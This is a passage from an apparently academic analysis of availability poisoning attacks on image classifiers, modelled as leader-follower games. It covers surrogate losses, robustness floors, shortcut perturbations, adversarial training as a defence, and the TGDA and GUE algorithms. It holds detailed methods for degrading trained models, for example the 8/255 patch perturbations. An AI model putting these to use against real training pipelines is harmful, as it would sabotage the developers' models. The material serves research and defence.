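The first term rewards the attacker for making the true class unlikely, and the second penalises an uneven spread over the wrong classes. In the confident mistake, the first term is almost at its maximum, but the penalty is 4.60, even though accuracy does not depend on that spread. If the attacker used log(1 − p_y) alone, the confident mistake would rank first, but the first two predictions would still be in the wrong order.

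With only two classes, there is one wrong class and so no penalty for unevenness. L_sur then ranks models P and Q correctly, with averages of −0.67 and −0.64, because one huge mistake can no longer dominate the average. But L_sur has no lower bound, so one confident, correct prediction can dominate it instead. A model with a margin loss of −10 on one test point and 0.1 on the other nine has an average L_sur of −1.58 and an accuracy of 10%. A model with a margin loss of −0.1 on all ten has an average of −0.74 and an accuracy of 100%. The attacker wants a high average and therefore prefers the second model.

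The upper bound does give the attacker a guarantee that cross-entropy cannot. If a model labels an example correctly, its smallest wrong-class probability is below 1/K, so L_sur is below −log K. Every correct prediction therefore falls short of the maximum by more than log(K/(K − 1)), which is 0.105 for ten classes. If the average of L_sur is within δ of its maximum, then

accuracy ≤ δ / log(K/(K − 1)).

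If the average of L_sur were within 0.01 of its maximum, accuracy would be at most 9.5% on the data the attacker averages over. When the gap is larger than 0.105, the bound exceeds 100% and does not restrict accuracy. L_sur is therefore a reliable guide for an attack that almost reaches the maximum, but it can mislead an attacker choosing between two attacks that only partly succeed.

### When the attacker uses the victim's own loss

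A zero-sum attacker maximises the victim's training loss instead of the loss on clean data. The zero-sum form of Lu and colleagues' attack on the three-layer network failed, and the table adds results for their other two MNIST victims. Results are drops in test accuracy in percentage points, so a negative drop means accuracy rose.

| Victim | Drop, attacker maximises clean loss | Drop, attacker maximises training loss |
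|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.02 |
| Three-layer network | 1.50 | −0.03 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | −0.42 |

The convolutional network even became more accurate, at 99.55% instead of 99.13%.

The payoff can't be the whole explanation for logistic regression, because an older zero-sum attack called Min-max lowered the same victim's accuracy by 2.55 points in the same paper. For the two networks, the accuracies reported for Min-max match those in the zero-sum test to two decimal places. Both tables may therefore report the same runs, in which case the evidence against a shared loss for networks comes from only one attack.

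We still have good reason to expect this failure under injection, because the training loss includes the poisoned points. The attacker can raise it by adding points that are hard to fit, without affecting predictions on clean data. Suppose the victim is flexible enough to set its prediction at each training input separately, and fits 1,000 clean points almost perfectly. The attacker adds wrongly labelled copies of 30 of them. At each copied input, the victim has two conflicting labels and minimizes its loss by giving each a probability of one half. Each pair adds 2 log 2 to the total loss, so the average training loss rises from about 0 to 0.04, while the predictions everywhere else stay the same.

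Now suppose that with another set of 30 points, the victim can fit all 1,030 points perfectly but mislabels many new inputs. This poison is much more harmful, but a zero-sum attacker would reject it because it adds nothing to the training loss.

Lu and colleagues' label-flipping experiments show how little the first kind of poison can achieve. Adding wrongly labelled copies equal to 3% of the training data lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by 0.05 points and the convolutional network's by 0.01. With as many wrongly labelled copies as clean images, the drops were only 0.1 and 0.07 points, even though average cross-entropy is at least 0.69 on a training set where every image has two conflicting labels. The wrong labels in the larger test presumably varied, because if every 3 had a copy labelled 7, nothing in the training data would have distinguished the right label from the wrong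 one.

#### Aiming at a bad model

One remedy is to stop the attacker from choosing points that no useful model would fit. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang first pick a target model that does badly on clean data, usually by training on many flipped labels. Their improved Min-max attack still maximises the training loss, but each poisoned point must have a loss of at most τ under the target model. The target model therefore fits the poisoned points well and the victim's current model fits them badly, so the victim can lower its loss on them by moving towards the target model.

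In Lu and colleagues' tests, logistic regression lost 2.79 points under this attack, the same as under their own. The networks lost only 0.22 and 0.06 points. They attribute the smaller drops to the target model, because networks resist label flipping and so training them on flipped labels does not produce a bad model to aim for.

#### Perturbing the whole training set

A shared loss can work better when the attacker perturbs every training example. Lu and colleagues argue that the attacker can then no longer put all the loss on a few added points while the clean ones keep the model accurate, because no clean points remain. They applied the zero-sum version of their attack to all of CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 trained on the result had 16.65% test accuracy. Huang and colleagues' error-minimising images gave 19.93%, but the comparison is not fair because Lu and colleagues did not explicitly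 limit the size of their changes.

Lu and colleagues' attacker tried to raise the victim's training loss and Huang and colleagues' attacker lowered it, yet both made the victim almost useless. So training loss on poisoned data is a poor measure of a poison's strength, even when the attacker controls the whole training set.

### When does a surrogate agree with accuracy?

Developers minimise cross-entropy every day and get accurate classifiers, and a well-developed theory explains why. Consider two classes, and let r be the probability that the label at a given input is positive. If the model's score there is f and the loss is φ(f) for a positive example and φ(−f) for a negative one, the expected loss is

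rφ(f) + (1 − r)φ(−f).

Roughly, the loss is classification-calibrated if minimising this expression always gives f the sign of the more likely label. For a convex φ, this holds exactly when φ is differentiable at 0 and slopes downwards there. Cross-entropy is calibrated, with its minimum at f = log(r/(1 − r)), which is positive when r is above one half. With a calibrated loss, as a model's average loss approaches the lowest that any function could achieve, its error rate also approaches the lowest possible.

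This guarantee covers only the distribution that the training data come from, so it does not protect a victim who trains on poisoned data. It also assumes that the model can give each input any score, independently of the others. Margin loss is calibrated for two classes, since φ(f) = −f slopes downwards at 0. Minimizing it still produced the 80% classifier in the counterexample to Theorem 4.4, because a straight line with bounded coefficients cannot give every input its best score.

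With three or more classes, margin loss can fail even without this restriction. Suppose the labels at some input have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the model scores the first class ahead of the other two by d, its expected margin loss is −0.4d + 0.6d = 0.2d, which is lowest at d = 0, where all three classes tie. This matters little for clear photographs, where one label is nearly certain, but it matters more for data with ambiguous labels.

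An attacker has a further problem, because the theory is about minimising a loss and the attacker maximises one. A two-class model that makes a mistake gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy on that example is at least log 2. Therefore

error rate ≤ average cross-entropy / log 2.

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the error rate, so lowering it forces the error rate down too, which helps the developer. But an attacker can raise the bound without raising the error rate, and for model P the error rate barely changes.

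The same asymmetry affects research on evasion. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, splits the error rate under attack into the ordinary error rate and the error from inputs that the model labels correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attack to succeed. It uses the theory of calibrated losses to derive a differentiable upper bound on the total, the kind of bound a defender needs.

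In adversarial training, however, a simulated attacker also maximises the surrogate, and *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) notes that researchers have paid little attention to the effects of this substitution there. The ten-class table shows one possible effect. If one shift of an image leads to the first prediction and another to the second, an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first shift, even though only the second makes the model misclassify the image.

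The losses rank poisons differently because the attacker has to choose among the models that the victim's hypothesis class contains and its training can reach. If the attacker could set the victim's scores on clean data directly, within some fixed range, one model would maximize cross-entropy, margin loss and L_sur at once. It would give the true class the lowest allowed score and every other class the highest, so it would be wrong every time.

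## How do the hypothesis class and the training algorithm decide what a poison can do?

The attacker can only push the victim towards models that the victim's hypothesis class contains and its training algorithm can reach. The class sets a lower bound on the guaranteed accuracy V(A), and this bound is probably high for image classifiers. The accuracy of trained networks still falls far below it, because training picks particular models from the many that fit the poisoned data.

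### One robust model limits every perturbation attack

Suppose the attacker can shift each coordinate of each training input by at most ε. Suppose also that the victim's class contains a model θ_r that is accurate on clean data and has a low loss everywhere near the training points. That is, for every training example (x, y) and every allowed shift δ,

L_c(x + δ, y; θ_r) < η.

Whatever poison A the attacker chooses, each of its shifts is one of these δ, so the training loss J_c(A, θ_r) is below η. If the loss is never negative, the minimum training loss m(A) is at least 0, and

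J_c(A, θ_r) < η ≤ m(A) + η.

This makes θ_r a near-best response to every poison A, including the equilibrium poison, so V(A) is at least the accuracy of θ_r. If θ_r has 95% clean accuracy, no perturbation attack can guarantee an accuracy below 95%. The same bound holds if the worst-case loss of θ_r is below η on average over the training set, even if it is higher on some examples.

The argument holds only if the training loss cannot be negative, as with cross-entropy. Margin loss can be negative, so some other model might have a loss far below zero on the poisoned data, and θ_r's loss could then exceed the minimum by more than η.

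The weights must also be able to grow large enough to bring θ_r's cross-entropy close to zero. If θ_r scores the true class above every other class by at least γ at every allowed shift, multiplying its last layer by c widens the gap to at least cγ. With K classes, its cross-entropy is then at most log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−cγ)), which for ten classes is below 0.01 once cγ exceeds 6.8. The existence theorem requires bounded weights, and a tight bound could rule out such a large c.

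The argument depends most on the size of η. It gives no lower bound if every accurate model has a worst-case loss above η. It also doesn't limit an attacker who plans only for exact best responses.

Injection is different because the added points can have wrong labels, which an accurate model will not fit. If the attacker adds 3% as many points as there are in the clean data, they make up 2.9% of the training set. An accurate model that gives each wrong label a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 on each added point, which adds 0.20 to its average loss. The model is still guaranteed to be a near-best response if η exceeds 0.20 plus its loss on the clean data, but this requires a much larger tolerance.

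### Do image classifiers this robust exist?

Perturbation could defeat every model if it made images from different classes identical. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest training image of another class, defining distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value. The smallest distance was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 54 of the 255 steps, so an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8 steps cannot make two such images identical. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220.

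They also proved that if any two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is correct on every example under every shift of up to r. On CIFAR-10, a training image shifted by 8 steps is at most 8 steps from its own class and at least 46 steps from any other.

Distance between classes alone does not make such a classifier accurate on new images, because it represents each class only by its training examples. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to its own. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports different accuracies under attack for altered versions of MNIST with the same distance between classes.

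Yang and colleagues therefore also looked for accurate, robust neural networks. They trained a wide residual network, a larger relative of the ResNet-18, and included the test images in its training data. It reached 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 99.99% under shifts of up to 0.031, or about 8/255. Training on test images is valid here, though not in most experiments, because the class only has to contain the network, even if the victim could not find it. If the attacker measures damage on that test set, such a network can bring the floor close to 100%. It may do worse on new images, so the floor for the whole distribution D is less certain.

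Networks trained without the test images give a lower floor. Yang and colleagues' network, trained with the robust method TRADES, reached 85.55% clean test accuracy, against 93.81% for ordinary training. Under attack, it labelled 94.3% of the training images correctly. Each mislabelled image has a loss of at least log 2, so the network's average worst-case loss is at least 0.04. The true average is probably higher, because correct predictions also have some loss and the ten-step attack may have missed the worst shifts. If η exceeds the true average, no poison within 8/255 can guarantee an accuracy below 85.55%.

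In practice, several attacks reduce accuracy to less than 20%, far below these floors, because training need not find the most accurate model that fits the poisoned data.

### A poison that adds a shortcut

A linear classifier is enough to show how this can happen. Each input has one "shape" coordinate, equal to 0.5 for positives and −0.5 for negatives. It also has 3,072 "background" coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values. These all equal 4/255 in a bright image and −4/255 in a dark one. Half of each class is bright and half is dark, so brightness doesn't help tell the classes apart.

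The attacker adds 8/255 to every background coordinate of the positives and subtracts 8/255 from those of the negatives. Each background coordinate in the poisoned data is then 4/255 or 12/255 for positives and −4/255 or −12/255 for negatives, so its sign determines the label, but only in the training set.

The victim trains with cross-entropy, and each weight must lie between −10 and 10. A model with a weight of 10 on shape and 0 on the background has 100% clean accuracy. Its margin is at least 4.69 under every allowed shift, so its loss never exceeds 0.0092. V(A) is therefore 100% for every poison when η = 0.01.

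The exact best response to this poison is a different model, with all weights at 10, because raising any weight lowers the loss on every training example. The background then contributes 482 to the score of a clean image and the shape contributes only 5, so the model labels images by their brightness and is right half the time.

The guaranteed accuracy under this poison also depends on which coordinates the victim's class allows it to use.

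| Coordinates available | Exact best response | Responses within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 100% | 100% |
| Background only | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 100% |

Enlarging the class can therefore raise or lower V(A). One of the added models may be both accurate and near-best, as when a victim with a tolerance of 0.01 gains access to shape. But the added models can also reduce the minimum training loss, so that an accurate model is no longer near-best. This happens in the exact case when a victim that could use only shape gains access to the background.

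A model whose worst-case loss is below η can never drop out in this way, because the minimum loss cannot fall below zero. If a class contains such a model, every class that extends it has a floor at least as high.

### Which model does training select?

With a tolerance of 0.01, the victim in this example could end up with 50% or 100% accuracy, and gradient descent leads to 50%. When gradient descent trains a linear classifier on separable data with cross-entropy, the weights approach the direction that gives the widest margin for weights of a given overall size. In this example, the ratio of the shape weight to each background weight in that direction is 0.5 to 4/255.

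On the hardest training examples, shape then contributes 0.25 to the margin and the background 0.76. Each background shift is tiny, but all 3,072 point the same way. On a clean image whose brightness disagrees with its label, the background outweighs the shape, so the model misclassifies the image.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found signs of the same mechanism in real attacks. They took only the perturbations from several attacks on CIFAR-10 and gave each one the label of its image. A linear model fit these labels with 91.5% to 100% training accuracy, depending on the attack, compared with 49.9% for a linear model trained on the clean images. The attacks had different objectives, including raising the loss and lowering it, but all added a pattern much simpler than the contents of the photographs.

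To test whether such a pattern is enough, they made perturbations without solving an optimisation problem. For each class, they drew random points around one corner of a high-dimensional cube, turned each coordinate into an 8-by-8 patch of pixels, and scaled down the result. This took less than three seconds for CIFAR-10, while Huang and colleagues' error-minimising perturbations took about an hour. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images had 13.54% test accuracy, compared with 94.69% when trained on clean ones.

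An attacker can thus do great damage without predicting the victim's best response, as long as the victim's training favours simple patterns. Other details of training also matter. When Yu and colleagues gave each pixel its own random value instead of using patches, test accuracy stayed high, probably because random cropping and flipping during training disrupted the finer pattern.

The poison's effect also depends on the architecture. With the patches, test accuracy was 28.3% for VGG-11, an older convolutional network, and 10.6% for DenseNet-121, a deeper one. Each figure is the accuracy of a single trained model, and neither model's class contains the other's, so we can infer little from these results about how V(A) changes with class size.

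The shortcut also has to work on nearly all of the training data. When Yu and colleagues poisoned 90% of the images, the victim reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 82.6% when trained on the clean 10% alone. A model that relies only on the added pattern cannot fit the clean images, so it has to learn other features to fit them.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) extends the shortcut account by constructing the perturbations with only linear classifiers. The attacker needs no neural network to stand in for the victim, so it does not solve the neural-network game.

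#### A shortcut need not be linear

*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) reports an exception to the linear pattern. Autoregressive perturbations follow rules that relate each pixel to its neighbours. A linear model could fit only 39.58% of them, compared with 53.88% of clean images, but a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images still fell to chance accuracy. Whether a pattern works as a shortcut therefore depends on the victim model. Convolutional networks process small neighbourhoods of pixels, so such a rule may be simple for them even though it is hard for a linear model.

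They also showed how a victim can exploit the linear kind. The victim first trains a linear classifier on the poisoned images to find one direction in pixel space for each class. It then removes those ten directions from every image and trains a network on the result. Against poisons that add the same pattern to every image in a class, this often worked better than adversarial training and took a fraction of the computation. In effect, the victim moves to a smaller hypothesis class whose models cannot use the shortcut.

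### Poisoned networks can still learn useful features

A network that scores 10% on clean images may still have learned something about them. The low score may come mainly from how its last layer combines the features that the earlier layers compute. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by freezing the earlier layers of a poisoned ResNet-18 and training a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. They repeated this for the network saved after each pass through the poisoned data and reported the best test accuracy.

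| Training data for the earlier layers | Best accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 35.97% |
| Error-maximising perturbations | 69.99% |
| One random noise pattern per class | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive perturbations | 58.73% |
| Error-minimising, separate for each image | 39.56% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 34.09% |

Six of the eleven poisons tested gave results at least ten points above that of random weights. With error-maximising perturbations, the features improved throughout training even as the network's own test accuracy fell below chance. With random noise and autoregressive patterns, useful features appeared early and then deteriorated. With error-minimising poisons, the features were little better than those of random weights.

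These results weaken the claim that unlearnable examples keep the information in photographs private, but they don't show that a victim could easily overcome the poison. Choosing the best of many saved networks by test accuracy inflates the result, and the victim also needs clean images. A victim with 5,000 clean images would do better to ignore the poisoned data, since Yu and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 82.6% accuracy from a clean sample of that size.

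The experiment helps explain how measured accuracy can be low while V(A) is high. Some poisoned networks are partway to a more accurate model, but nothing in the poisoned data makes training reach it.

### Putting the training algorithm into the game

If training consistently selects one kind of model, the attacker can plan for that kind of model instead of the whole near-best set. Let T(A, θ₀) be the model the victim's algorithm returns after training on A from starting weights θ₀. The attacker then minimises the clean accuracy of T(A, θ₀), with no ties to break because the algorithm returns one model.

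In *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, Arbel and Mairal (2022) developed a general theory of such games. Their selection map takes the leader's move and a starting point, and returns a critical point, where the gradient of the follower's objective is zero. If the starting point is already critical, the map must return it unchanged. One example is the limit of gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

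Near a local minimum, this limit provably exists and changes smoothly with the leader's move, under conditions that keep the local shape of the follower's objective stable. Without those conditions, a small change in the leader's move can turn a minimum into a saddle point, and the follower may end up at a quite different point.

An equilibrium in their game is a pair of moves at which the gradients of both objectives are zero, with the leader's gradient taking the follower's reaction into account. For an attacker, this means only that small changes to the poison have no first-order effect on the damage, so a very different poison could be much stronger. The selected model may also be far from a best response, since a critical point can have a high training loss.

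A globally strongest poison may not exist even when the training algorithm selects which minimizer the victim reaches. In the game with loss a(θ − a)², the attacker chooses a, and θ is the victim's accuracy. Gradient flow from θ₀ = 0.5 converges to θ = a if a > 0, but θ stays at 0.5 if a = 0 because the loss is flat. The attacker can therefore bring the accuracy as close to 0 as it likes but never to 0 itself, so for every positive a, a smaller positive a is a stronger poison.

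Stopping training after a fixed time solves this problem. The accuracy after time t is

a + (0.5 − a)e^(−2at),

which is continuous in a. For t = 100, the best move is about 0.023 and leaves an accuracy of 0.028. With ten times as much training, the best move is about 0.0035 and the accuracy 0.004. A short training run does the same job here as a positive tolerance η, because it prevents the victim from reacting sharply to tiny differences in the data.

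More generally, suppose the victim takes a fixed number of gradient steps on a smooth loss, with its random choices fixed in advance. The final weights then depend continuously on A. If ties count as errors, accuracy cannot jump upward at a limit point, so the attacker has a strongest poison against that training run. This result needs neither a tolerance nor a bound on the weights, but it doesn't cover the many real networks whose loss is not smooth because they use functions with kinks.

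#### Starting afresh or carrying on

Which poison is strongest also depends on the victim's starting weights. In the shortcut example, a victim that starts from the accurate shape-only model has a training loss of only 0.007 on the poisoned data. Its gradients are small, so it can keep its accuracy for a long time, while a victim that starts from zero weights soon learns the shortcut.

*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of simulating a follower. A *cold start* retrains the follower from the same initial weights each time the leader's move changes, while a *warm start* continues from the follower's current weights. The two give the same result if the follower trains to convergence on a strongly convex objective. Otherwise they can differ greatly, and neither generally gives the optimistic or the pessimistic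 solution.

The experiments concerned dataset distillation, where the leader tries to help the follower by designing a few artificial examples so that a model trained on them does well on the original data. In one test, the leader designed a single image and label to train a linear classifier of handwritten digits.

| Follower | Accuracy on the original digits |
|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% |
| Warm start | 90.8% |
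| Retrained on the final image from the warm start | 12.9% |

The warm-start model had trained on a long sequence of changing images and retained information from all of them. The final image contained almost none of that information, so a new model trained on it did little better than guessing.

The same thing could mislead a poisoning attacker who updates a poison and a simulated victim in turn. The simulated victim may become inaccurate because of the whole sequence of poisons, but the attacker publishes only the last one. The earlier poisons don't affect a real victim that trains from scratch, so the attacker should judge the published poison by training a new model on it. If a developer continually updates the same model and the attacker can keep changing the training data, the strongest attack may be a sequence of poisons.

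### Victims who respond at random

Real training is partly random, so the poisoner might prefer to minimise the victim's average accuracy. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studies a follower that chooses randomly in a network security game. The defender leads by setting the probabilities of where decoys are placed, and the attacker follows by choosing one of finitely many targets. The attacker picks target j with a probability proportional to exp(λU_j), where U_j is its expected payoff from that target. If λ = 0, it chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows, it concentrates on its best targets.

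Rahman and colleagues proved that the leader has an optimal strategy for every λ, without any rule for breaking ties. The follower's probabilities change continuously with the leader's strategy, so the leader's expected payoff is continuous and attains its maximum. They also proved that the follower assigns equal probability to exactly tied targets. A leader who assumes that ties will be broken in its favor therefore overestimates its payoff, by about half a point in one of their two example networks and about seventeen points in the other.

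The existence argument also applies to poisoning. Suppose the victim draws θ from a compact set Θ with probability density proportional to exp(−λJ_c(A, θ)). If the training loss is continuous, the expected clean accuracy changes continuously with A, even though accuracy itself jumps as θ changes. Some poison in Γ therefore gives the lowest expected accuracy.

This attacker can choose a different poison than a pessimistic attacker would. In the earlier example, poison 1 could lead to 5%, 60% or 90% accuracy and poison 2 to 30%, 35% or 90%. With λ = 10 and the same training losses as before, the expected accuracy is 27.7% under poison 1 and 36.3% under poison 2, so this attacker chooses poison 1, whereas a pessimistic attacker with a tolerance of 0.1 chose poison 2.

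As λ grows, the leader's best expected payoff in Rahman and colleagues' game approaches the optimistic value if the leader can make its preferred response the follower's only best response with an arbitrarily small loss of payoff. Even then, the leader's best strategy need not approach the optimistic one.

The exponential rule is only a rough model of neural-network training. It gives two models with the same training loss the same density, but gradient descent may reach one easily and the other almost never. A more realistic attacker would average the accuracy of T(A, θ₀) over the victim's random starting weights and data orders. If each of these training runs depends continuously on A, some poison minimizes the average accuracy.

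### Why adversarial training helps

Adversarial training changes which models count as near-best. If the victim's radius ε_d is at least as large as the attacker's ε, the clean input x lies within that radius of x + A(x, y). The victim's worst-case loss on the poisoned example is therefore at least its ordinary loss on the clean one. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) proves that, over whole distributions, the adversarial loss on the poisoned data is an upper bound on the ordinary loss on the original data.

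Let m_adv(A) be the lowest adversarial training loss the victim can reach on A. Every near-best response has an average loss below m_adv(A) + η on the clean training inputs. A model that relies only on the shortcut has a high loss on those inputs, so it cannot be near-best if m_adv(A) + η is small. Under ordinary training, having a robust model in the hypothesis class raises the accuracy of the most accurate near-best response but leaves inaccurate ones in the set. Adversarial training can remove the inaccurate ones, which limits even an optimistic attacker.

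For m_adv(A) to be small, the class must contain a model that is robust over a larger radius, because the attacker can move an input by ε and the simulated attack can move it by another ε_d. If some model has an average worst-case loss of ρ within ε + ε_d of the clean training inputs, then m_adv(A) is at most ρ. Each mislabeled input has a loss of at least log 2, so every near-best response mislabels less than a fraction (ρ + η)/log 2 of the clean training inputs. With ρ = η = 0.02, this bound is 5.8%.

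This bound applies to training images, and adversarially trained networks often do worse on new ones. One that Yang and colleagues trained labelled 99.84% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 83.51% of the test images.

The victim can also defeat the poison by training with a smaller radius than the attacker's. In the shortcut example, the background of the hardest training examples is 4/255 away from zero. If the victim maximizes the worst-case margin with a radius of 2/255, half of that signal remains, and the model still labels clean images by their brightness. At 4/255 none of the signal remains, so the model uses only shape and reaches 100% accuracy, even though the attacker's radius is 8/255.

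Liu and colleagues saw a similar change in their experiments with a poison of radius 8/255. Adversarial training with a radius of 2/255 raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 13.25% to only 22.55%, but a radius of 4/255 raised it to 76.96%. The same training on clean images gave 89.82%. When they designed the poison for a victim that uses adversarial training at 4/255, accuracy fell to 52.79%. The upper bound does not rule this out, because the victim's radius was only half the attacker's.

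## Can the equilibrium be computed, and how strong are the poisons found?

No known method provably finds the equilibrium poison for a neural network. Two algorithms are designed to find it, one for injection and one for perturbation, and both produce damaging poisons. But in the experiments published with them, poisons made by other methods sometimes did more damage to the same victims.

### Differentiating through the victim's training

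To improve a poison step by step, an attacker needs to know how a small change to it would affect the trained model's loss on clean data. The poison A affects that loss, J_a(θ), only through the weights θ_A that the victim reaches:

dJ_a/dA = ∇_θ J_a(θ_A) · dθ_A/dA.

The last factor looks hard to compute, because θ_A is the result of a whole training run. But the training loss has a zero gradient at θ_A whatever the poison is, and differentiating that condition with respect to A gives

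H · dθ_A/dA + C = 0, so dθ_A/dA = −H⁻¹C.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. C contains the mixed second derivatives, taken once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the poison. If the training loss is nearly flat in some direction, H⁻¹ is large there, and a small change in the data can move the weights far.

In the class-mean example, the second derivative of the training loss with respect to a is 24 and the mixed derivative with respect to a and p is −4. The formula gives da/dp = 4/24 = 1/6, which agrees with the exact response a = (5 + p)/6.

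Lu and colleagues use this formula in total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). In each round, the attacker takes one step to raise the clean loss, and a simulated victim then takes 20 ordinary training steps on the clean and poisoned data. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian would have more than 100 trillion entries. TGDA avoids computing the full matrix by finding the product of H⁻¹ and ∇_θ J_a with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the products of H with a series of vectors. The conjugate gradient method assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which may not be true partway through training a neural network.

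The attacker also trains its own network, which takes clean labelled images and returns altered images with the same labels, so it can produce thousands of poisoned points at once. The older back-gradient attack optimises points one at a time and differentiates through a limited number of training steps. It ran for 2,153 hours against the convolutional network for handwritten digits and lowered accuracy by 0.09 percentage points, while TGDA ran for 75 hours and lowered it by 1.11.

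### Turning the victim's training into a constraint

*BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that avoids the Hessian altogether. Liu, Wang and Gao built their attack, the Game Unlearnable Example (GUE), on this method.

Let s(θ) be the clean score that the attacker wants to minimise, and let m(A) again be the lowest training loss the victim can reach on A. The bilevel problem is then equivalent to

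minimise s(θ) over A and θ, subject to q(A, θ) = J_c(A, θ) − m(A) ≤ 0.

Since q is never negative, the constraint holds only when θ is an exact best response. A gradient method needs the derivative of m(A) = J_c(A, θ_A). Changing A affects this loss directly and by moving θ_A, but the second effect is zero to first order because θ_A minimises the loss. Therefore ∇m(A) = ∇_A J_c(A, θ_A), so the method needs only first derivatives.

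BOME replaces θ_A with θ′, the weights that result from a few gradient steps on the training loss, ten by default, starting from the current θ. It then moves A and θ together in the direction

−(∇s + λ∇q), where λ = max(ρ − ⟨∇s, ∇q⟩/‖∇q‖², 0).

The weight λ is just large enough to make q fall at a rate of at least ρ‖∇q‖². If lowering the clean score already reduces q this fast, λ is zero and the constraint does not affect the step. Liu and colleagues set ρ to 1.5.

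In GUE the clean score depends only on θ, so the poison changes only through the constraint, in the direction

−λ[∇_A J_c(A, θ) − ∇_A J_c(A, θ′)].

Here θ is a model that the algorithm has been pushing towards bad predictions on clean images, and θ′ is a nearby model that fits the poisoned images better. The step alters the poisoned images to lower the training loss of θ relative to that of θ′. If the process succeeds, a model that is bad on clean data fits the poisoned data as well as nearby models do.

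### The algorithm solves the optimistic problem

Liu and colleagues' existence theorem covers a pessimistic attacker, but their algorithm minimises over the poison and the model jointly. It therefore simulates the victim in the attacker's favour, by searching for the least accurate model that still fits the data.

For example, when the training loss is a(θ − a)², joint minimisation leads to a = 0, which guarantees the attacker nothing.

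The two problems have the same solution if each poison has a single best response, but with large networks there are usually many. Within each step, a pessimistic algorithm would also have to search for the most accurate model that fits the current poison.

The theorem also fixes a tolerance η, whereas the algorithm only requires θ to fit the data as well as θ′ does. If θ is far from a minimum, θ′ may still be far from one after ten more gradient steps, so a model that is not near-best can satisfy the constraint. GUE also solves a different game from the theorem's because it searches only the poisons that its generator network can produce and scores them on the training set.

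In TGDA, the simulated victim only lowers the training loss and doesn't break ties for or against the attacker, so the outcome depends on where the victim starts and how it trains. Lu and colleagues normally let the simulated victim continue from its current weights. When they restarted it from the same pretrained weights in every round, the accuracy drop on handwritten digits shrank from 2.79 to 2.41 points for logistic regression, from 1.50 to 1.27 for the three-layer network and from 1.11 to 0.80 for the convolutional network.

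### What does convergence certify?

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) point out in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that finding the global solution is NP-hard in general, even in zero-sum games. Liu and Chawla had noted the same of linear Stackelberg games. These are worst-case results, so they do not show that poisoning a particular ResNet-18 is hard. Still, *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) cites the computation needed to solve the bilevel problem as a reason why attackers turn to heuristics.

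Gradient methods look for a local solution instead. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) defines a differential Stackelberg equilibrium as a point where the follower's gradient and the leader's total derivative, which includes the follower's reaction, are both zero. The leader's second derivative must also satisfy the condition for a strict local optimum.

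A local optimum can be much worse for the attacker than the global one. In the class-mean example, an attacker who starts with the two points at p = 3 does more damage by moving right and ends at the boundary, p = 5, where accuracy is 91.7% and no small move lowers it. The strongest poison is at p = −5, where accuracy is 87.5%, but to reach it the attacker would have to pass through p = 1, where the poison has no effect.

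Fiez and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games, the stable points of their learning process are differential Stackelberg equilibria. In other games it can also settle at other points, and poisoning is usually not zero-sum. Their analysis also requires the leader's step size to become vanishingly small compared with the follower's. TGDA keeps both step sizes fixed. Lu and colleagues found stronger poisons when they gave the attacker 20 steps for each step of the victim, which is the opposite of what the theory requires. These poisons lowered accuracy by 3.06 points for logistic regression and 1.71 for the three-layer network, and finding them took ten times as much computation as the default setting.

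The true equilibrium may even be a point where a gradient method would not stop. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the leader chooses x to minimise 0.2xy − cos y, and the follower chooses y between −2π and 2π to maximise it. The leader's best move is x = 0, where the follower is indifferent between y = π and y = −π. If the follower plays π, the leader's slope is 0.2π, so a gradient step lowers x. The follower then prefers −π, and the next step raises x again. Jin and colleagues also proved that some smooth games on compact sets have no local equilibrium, although a global one always exists.

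For BOME, Ye and colleagues proved convergence in terms of the quantity

K(A, θ) = min ‖∇s + λ∇q‖² + q(A, θ), with the minimum over λ ≥ 0.

The first term is small if no slight change in A and θ would lower the clean score without worsening the fit. The second is small if θ fits the poisoned data almost as well as possible. With a suitable step size, the bound on the smallest K found in N steps shrinks like N^(−1/4), apart from an error that depends on the number of inner steps. Halving the N^(−1/4) part takes 16 times as many steps.

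This theorem assumes that each poison has exactly one best response and that a small training gradient implies a nearly minimal training loss. Under the first assumption, the optimistic and pessimistic problems coincide, so the theorem does not cover the cases where GUE's mismatch matters. Ye and colleagues also consider victims with several local minima, but for these they use the point that gradient descent reaches from the current weights, which may be a poor local minimum.

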